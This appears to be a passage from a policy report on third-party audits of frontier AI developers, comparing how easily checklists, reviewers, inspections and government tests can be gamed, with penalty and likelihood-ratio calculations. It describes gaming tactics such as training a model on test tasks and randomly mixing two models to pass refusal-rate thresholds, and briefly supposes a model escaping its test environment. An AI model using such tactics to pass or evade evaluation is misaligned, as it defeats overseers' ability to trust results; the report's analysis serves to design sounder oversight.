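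These measures could fill part of the gap that Desai describes, because the state can use a registry to require auditors to prove their competence and list their clients. But California's main AI safety law, SB 53, does not currently require developers to hire the auditors that the state will regulate. Registration alone may not prevent gaming either, since Gujarat's auditors were already certified. A registry will do more if officials re-check a sample of each auditor's work and remove auditors who get it wrong.

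### Whether enough auditors exist

An auditor of AI developers needs to understand frontier models and know how to audit. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of firm on these two abilities, and none scored high on both.

| Kind of firm | Expertise in AI | Experience of compliance reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Large accounting firms | Low | High |
| AI evaluation groups, such as METR | High | Low |
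| Consulting firms, such as Accenture | Low | Low |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium |
| Law firms | Low | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and are slightly out of date. METR has since published three reviews of Anthropic's arguments, and Faculty, a specialist AI business, leads Accenture's work. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation group. This would cover both columns, but it would make contracts more complicated and leave some doubt about who is responsible for a mistake.

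Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. His reason is that auditors can't audit a job they don't understand. Few organisations outside the developers could assemble such a team, and the developers are competing for the same people.

A shortage of qualified auditors weakens several remedies. Gujarat had no such shortage. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were active there, and more of them wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. If only three teams are fit to audit a frontier developer, random assignment will give each developer its preferred auditor a third of the time. Officials may also hesitate to ban a careless auditor if only two others remain. The money from Anthropic and Accenture could ease the shortage, but auditors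 trained with a developer's money may find it awkward to judge that developer.

### Cost, secrecy and friendship

Critics object that audits are expensive. Audits require fees and the time of managers, lawyers and engineers, and some of that burden is the same for a small company as for a large one. Illinois limits its audits to large developers, which can afford them. A low price may also be a sign of a poor audit. In Gujarat, the usual price was low because auditors were leaving out the work, and the reformed audits paid nearly twice as much.

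Concerns about secrecy are harder to dismiss, because an auditor may see security weaknesses, unreleased models or the details of a training method. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend reading rooms, logs of every file a reviewer opens, and separate access for each member of the team. Such precautions can make an audit harder to re-check. Illinois lets a developer forbid auditors from making copies or taking notes, so a second auditor could repeat the first one's work only if the developer had kept the same files in the same state.

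Auditors who work inside a company may also grow too fond of it. Responding to Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, Chiodo describes auditors getting a badge and a desk, enjoying Friday drinks with the staff and then finding their new friends hard to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, and they can hardly question employees without getting to know them. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. Regular rotation would also help, but there are too few auditors. Auditors who keep their distance can still be compromised. Those in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each factory, yet the fee still led them to distort their reports.

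Anthropic also keeps the right to redact evaluators' findings that contain proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Its chief executive has said the company cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Edwards doubts that Anthropic will respect this limit, because she expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. An evaluator could test this by publishing the number of redactions, the company's reason for each, and whether the evaluator agreed.

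Brundage and colleagues share the worry that audits will turn into box-ticking. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones a company has picked, and they want a government-backed body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Such a body would face a trade-off that Gujarat's regulator did not. It could easily check facts such as the date of a test and pay auditors for reporting them accurately. It would struggle to score an auditor's opinion of the test's quality, because capable reviewers often disagree. If pay depends on what is easy to check, auditors will concentrate on those facts rather than on judging whether the tests were good.

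### What the first audits would have to publish

A published summary saying that a developer "substantially complied" would give readers almost no way to tell a good audit from a lenient one. To judge the auditor, they would need to know what the audit covered and left out, which documents and people the auditor asked for and did not get, and what other business the auditor does with the developer. They would also need the findings from before the developer commented on them. METR's first review of Anthropic included some of this information, such as how many issues METR had dropped after Anthropic responded.

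None of that would show whether the findings were true. For that, a second team, which the developer neither chooses nor pays, would have to repeat part of the work and publish how often it disagreed. The size of the sample matters. With Gujarat's rate of 20%, an auditor who made ten false findings would have a good chance of exposure, if the second team picked each finding independently:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

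An auditor who lied about only one crucial conclusion would go undetected 80% of the time. An AI audit may depend on only a few major conclusions, such as whether the safety committee saw the worst test result before it approved a release. The second team should re-check all of these and a sample of the rest.

Readers can also look for suspicious patterns across audits. In Gujarat, so many factories reportedly polluted just under the limit that the audits looked suspicious even before anyone re-measured the pollution. If the first Illinois audits all find substantial compliance with a few trivial lapses, that could mean that developers keep their promises, that the promises are easy to keep, or that auditors are lenient because they want to be rehired. An adequacy review would help identify easy promises, and re-checks would help identify lenient auditors. Later incidents can also test the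 quality of an audit. If a model escapes its test environment six months after a clean audit, the auditor should publish whether it examined the controls that failed and, if so, what it missed.

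## How gameable each standard is, compared by calculation

Checklists, reviewers and auditors can all let a careless developer through, but some are much easier to game than others. Two measures help compare them. The incentive measure is whether a developer saves money by faking, and the information measure is how much more outsiders should trust a developer that has passed.

Nobody has measured how often careful and careless AI developers pass each kind of check, and there are too few developers to get reliable figures soon. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies. Even if eight careful developers all passed a check, the true pass rate for careful developers could be as low as 69% at the 95% confidence level. The comparison of standards below therefore uses invented pass rates, and its ranking could be wrong if those guesses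 are wrong.

### When faking pays

A developer that cares only about money will fake a safety task when:

cost of faking + (chance of detection × penalty) < cost of doing the work

Suppose a month of thorough cyber testing costs $5 million, while running last year's easy exercises and writing them up costs $100,000. A developer that passes off the easy exercises as thorough testing saves $4.9 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the penalty for breaking its own framework is at most $1 million for a first violation. Even if it were certain to be caught, the developer would come out $3.9 million ahead. The $3 million maximum for a later violation would not deter it either.

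A court might count five skipped tests as five violations, which could raise the maximum penalty to $13 million. That would deter the developer only if the chance of being caught and sued were above 38%, and only the attorney general can sue under the act. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* quotes Attorney General Kwame Raoul conceding at the signing that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough".

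India's data protection law shows how much the size of the penalty matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to that law, using illustrative figures in which compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year and a sanctioned breach costs it 2.5 billion in penalties and 1 billion in reputational damage. Complying is then cheaper whenever the yearly chance of a sanctioned breach is above 2.9%. India's regulator should therefore worry mainly about detection, whereas better detection alone would not be enough in Illinois.

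California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion to train. That would deter the developer in the example at any detection chance above 4.9%, though only from violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The European maximum for a company with $10 billion in turnover is $300 million, which would deter the developer at any detection chance above 1.6%.

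The cost of doing the work is the hardest figure to estimate. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable". But Illinois's first penalty can be assessed without a precise estimate. If faking the work costs $100,000, the penalty fails to deter whenever doing the work costs more than $1.1 million.

### Adding lost reputation and contracts

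A developer caught faking may also lose customers, which could cost it far more than the fine. The table gives the loss, beyond Illinois's $1 million fine, that would cancel out the $4.9 million saving.

| Chance of detection | Extra loss needed to make faking unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 100% | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $8.8 million |
| 10% | $48 million |
| 1% | $489 million |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $48 million in less than two days, so losing one large customer could be enough at a 10% chance of detection. Customers have some reason to care about safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build on an AI system and will pay more for a safer one because they bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. In the model, competition among those firms generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. But customers can only pay for safety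 they can recognise, and they have little reason to pay to protect strangers, who would suffer most in a catastrophe.

Customers may also find it hard to switch sellers. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a seller that must meet a visible requirement before anyone will buy. The seller does no more than meet it, and does less to prevent harm than would be best for society. Customers who cannot easily switch gain little from evidence of a problem, so they look for less of it, which gives the seller even less reason to prevent harm.

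In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the seller does nothing. It falls to 37% when switching is hard and no independent auditor has access, and to 27% when switching is easier. Adding strong independent audit rights brings it to zero. These figures rest on simplifying assumptions, so the order of the results is more informative than their size. Customers give a developer some reason to be careful, but much less if nobody outside the company can produce evidence against it.

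### How much a pass tells an outsider

The information measure compares how often careful and careless developers pass:

ratio = chance that a careful developer passes ÷ chance that a careless developer passes

A pass with a ratio of 1 gives outsiders no information about whether the developer is careful. With a ratio of 2, a pass doubles the odds that the developer is careful, so even odds become two to one, a probability of 67%.

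The pollution audits in Gujarat provide real figures. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit for particulates, while re-checks put 59% above it. Suppose every violator the auditors reported was a real one. Out of 100 factories, all 41 that met the limit passed, and so did 52 of the 59 that broke it, or 88%. The ratio is:

1 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 1.13

A factory had a 41% chance of being within the limit before the audit and a 44% chance after passing it (41 of the 93 that passed), so the regulator learned almost nothing from an audit that cost money.

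Duflo and colleagues also published results across all the pollutants they measured, which allow the same calculation for the old and reformed systems.

| | Particulates, old system | All pollutants, old system | All pollutants, reformed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly within the limit | 41% | 56% | 62% |
| Violations that passed | 88% | 65% | 14% |
| Ratio | 1.13 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Chance of compliance after a pass | 44% | 66% | 92% |

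The reform made a pass much more informative, even though auditors took the same kind of measurements under both systems. All the ratios slightly overstate how informative a pass is, because they assume that auditors never reported a violation where there was none.

A ratio can also fall when faking becomes easier. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online job platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job, but the link between tailoring and employer replies weakened by 52%. Employers relied more on work histories, which a writing tool cannot supply. Regulators may similarly need to rely less on polished safety reports and more on test logs and interviews.

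Easy imitation could also hurt careful developers. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a model in which able people have to produce ever more impressive documents to stand out once AI helps weaker rivals copy them. This extra effort can outweigh what AI saves, even if readers can still tell the two groups apart. Evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, can reduce the wasted effort. For a safety team, the equivalent might be running a new test while an inspector watches.

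### Four checks with invented pass rates

The next table compares an artifact standard, which an official enforces by checking files, with three ways to enforce a process standard. Every pass rate is invented. The last two columns assume a 50% chance, before the check, that a developer is careful.

| Check | Careful developers that pass | Careless developers that pass | Ratio | Chance of being careful after a pass | Chance of being careful after a fail |
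|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File check | 98% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% | 17% |
| One reviewer of reasoning | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 62% | 29% |
| Majority of three independent reviewers | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 17% |
| Inspection of records and staff | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 70% | 8% |

The file check is an easy way to find the worst offenders here. Careful developers rarely forget to publish a report, so a developer without one is probably careless. But passing the check is almost no evidence that a developer can be trusted.

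Reviewing the reasoning gives outsiders more information but wrongly fails more models from careful developers. If careful developers release 20 models a year, a single reviewer wrongly fails 4 of them, the panel of three fails 2, the inspectors fail 1, and the file check fails one every two or three years.

The panel corrects many mistakes about careful developers, but it doesn't reduce mistakes about careless ones, because when each reviewer has an even chance of being fooled, the majority does too. With these figures, even a huge panel could not raise the ratio above 2, or the chance that a developer who passes is careful above 67%. Requiring all three reviewers to approve would raise that chance to 80%, because a careless developer would have to fool all of them, but it would also fail nearly half of the careful developers.

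*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) defines a good rule as one that keeps non-compliant companies out of the market and compliant ones in it. It proves that a regulator who sees only a model's outputs can achieve both aims only if every random mixture of failing models would also fail, a condition that checklists often don't meet.

Suppose a rule requires a service to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 90% in cybersecurity. One model refuses 100% in biology and 84% in cybersecurity, and another does the reverse. Either model would fail on its own. If the developer sends each request to one of them at random, the service refuses 92% in each subject and passes, although neither model has improved. An attacker who keeps asking will soon reach the model that is weaker in that subject. From outside, the service looks the same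 as a single model that refuses 92% in both subjects, but an inspector with access to the developer's systems could see the two models.

### When the ranking changes

Small changes to the invented figures can reorder the checks.

| Change | New ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A more demanding file check stops half of careless developers and still passes 98% of careful ones | 2.0 | It beats both kinds of review |
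| Each reviewer passes 40% of careless developers, not 50% | 2.0 for one, 2.5 for three | The panel beats inspection |
| Each reviewer passes 60% of careless developers | 1.3 for one, 1.4 for three | Both fall further behind inspection |
| Three reviewers always make the same mistakes | 1.6 | The panel is no better than one reviewer |
| Careless developers rehearse their staff, and 60% pass inspection | 1.6 | Inspection is no better than one reviewer |

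The first change is the most promising one for defenders of document rules. Requiring the baseline scores that STREAM calls for would move toward it, but nobody knows whether that would stop half of careless developers.

The last change accounts for reviews that are called "inspections" but are weak. Homewood and colleagues outline minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of a compliance review. A minimalist one, in which the company chooses the files and the interviewees, could easily pass 60% of careless developers.

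An outcome standard can do better or worse than any of these checks. Suppose a government allows a model onto the market only if expert testers fail in all 20 attempts to break into a network with it. A fairly safe model, with a 1% success rate per attempt, would pass 82% of the time, and a dangerous one, with a 10% rate, would pass 12% of the time. The ratio of these pass rates is 6.7, so a pass would raise the probability that a model is fairly safe from 50% to 87%. But if the dangerous model's developer had trained it on the test tasks so that it passed 90% of the time, the ratio would be 0.9, and a pass would be slight evidence that the model was dangerous.

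### Putting the two measures together

The simple incentive formula assumes that careful developers never fail. In practice some do, so being careful only reduces the chance of failing. Doing the work pays when:

(careless failure rate − careful failure rate) × cost of failing > money saved by faking

Suppose a failed check delays a launch and costs the developer $50 million in sales. Careless developers fail the file check 8 percentage points more often than careful ones, so being careful avoids an average loss of $4 million. Faking saves $4.9 million, so it still pays. Being careful avoids an average loss of $15 million under one reviewer and $27.5 million under inspection, so faking no longer pays in either case.

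If the only consequence of failing were a $1 million fine, being careful would be worth at most $550,000 under any of the four checks. A check that can delay a launch is therefore a much stronger deterrent than one that leads to a fine of that size, but it also makes wrongful failures more expensive. With a single reviewer, a careful developer would lose an average of $10 million per release to wrongful failures, and could fairly object to that.

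### Why rewarding the measurable part can backfire

The calculations so far treat the safety work as fixed, but a standard can change how people spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers may work harder on basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

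Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, though lateness is easy to measure and owners dislike it. A builder who earned a bonus for speed would spend less time on details that the owner cannot measure. Commercial construction contracts often do reward timely completion, because the work is more standardised and buyers can check its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed fee is the best way to pay the home builder if the measured and unmeasured parts of the job compete for the same time and the work is worthless without the unmeasured part.

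A safety team faces a similar choice between writing documents, which outsiders can count, and looking for dangers nobody has thought of, which they mostly cannot. Leaving out the terms for risk and measurement error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward on the measured task comes to:

value of an extra hour on documents − (value of an hour of searching × hours of searching lost)

Suppose an hour on documents is worth $100 to society and an hour of searching, which nobody can measure, is worth $400. If each extra hour on documents takes half an hour from searching, the best reward for that hour is $100 − $200, or −$100, so a rule should discourage extra paperwork. If each extra hour on documents instead prompts an extra quarter of an hour of searching, the best reward is $100 + $100, or $200, because rewarding the documents also increases searching.

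The case for document rules therefore depends on whether writing the documents helps people find dangers or takes time away from finding them. Requiring a report on how testers drew out a model's abilities may help, because someone has to ask whether the model had the right tools. Requiring 200 pages of general description probably takes time away from that work.

The argument also depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without a reward. This is plausible for safety staff who care about the danger, but a company that does not want to find problems may not give them the time. Dropping the document rule would not make such a company search more.

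Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways around the problem. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so a developer could have one team write reports and leave another free to search for safety problems. The risk is that the reporting team satisfies the auditors while everyone else ignores that team. An employer can also weaken the incentives for competing work. If safety staff earn a bonus when a model launches on time, removing it may improve the search more than any new reporting rule would.

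### The cheapest way to game each standard

Some remedies for gaming make detection more likely, and others reduce the penalty for disclosing a violation. Brundage and colleagues describe "safe harbor" rules, under which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or immunity. Certain serious or bad-faith cases would not qualify. These rules matter most for failures that only insiders can see, which are the least likely to be detected.

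| Standard and check | Cheapest form of gaming | Trace it leaves | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact: file check | Report accurately on tests that are too easy | Older models score just as well | Require a comparison with older models and human experts |
| Artifact: the company's own framework | Promise little, or reinterpret a promise before a launch | Words such as "may", and changes between versions | Make companies publish a new interpretation some weeks before relying on it |
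| Process: review of reasoning | Leave out the assumption that the argument depends on | Vague answers when a reviewer asks what else must be true | Written lists of assumptions, and planted flaws to test the reviewers |
| Process: inspection of records and staff | Hold every meeting after executives have already decided | Drafts that never change, and approvals dated after the launch decision | Have the committee list in advance the results that would stop a release |
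| Any standard checked by a hired auditor | Choose a lenient auditor | Clean reports from the same few firms, and later re-checks that disagree | Random assignment, pooled fees and re-checks of the main conclusions |
| Outcome: government test | Train the model on tasks like those in the test | A much worse result on new tasks | Change the tasks without notice and confirm which model the testers received |
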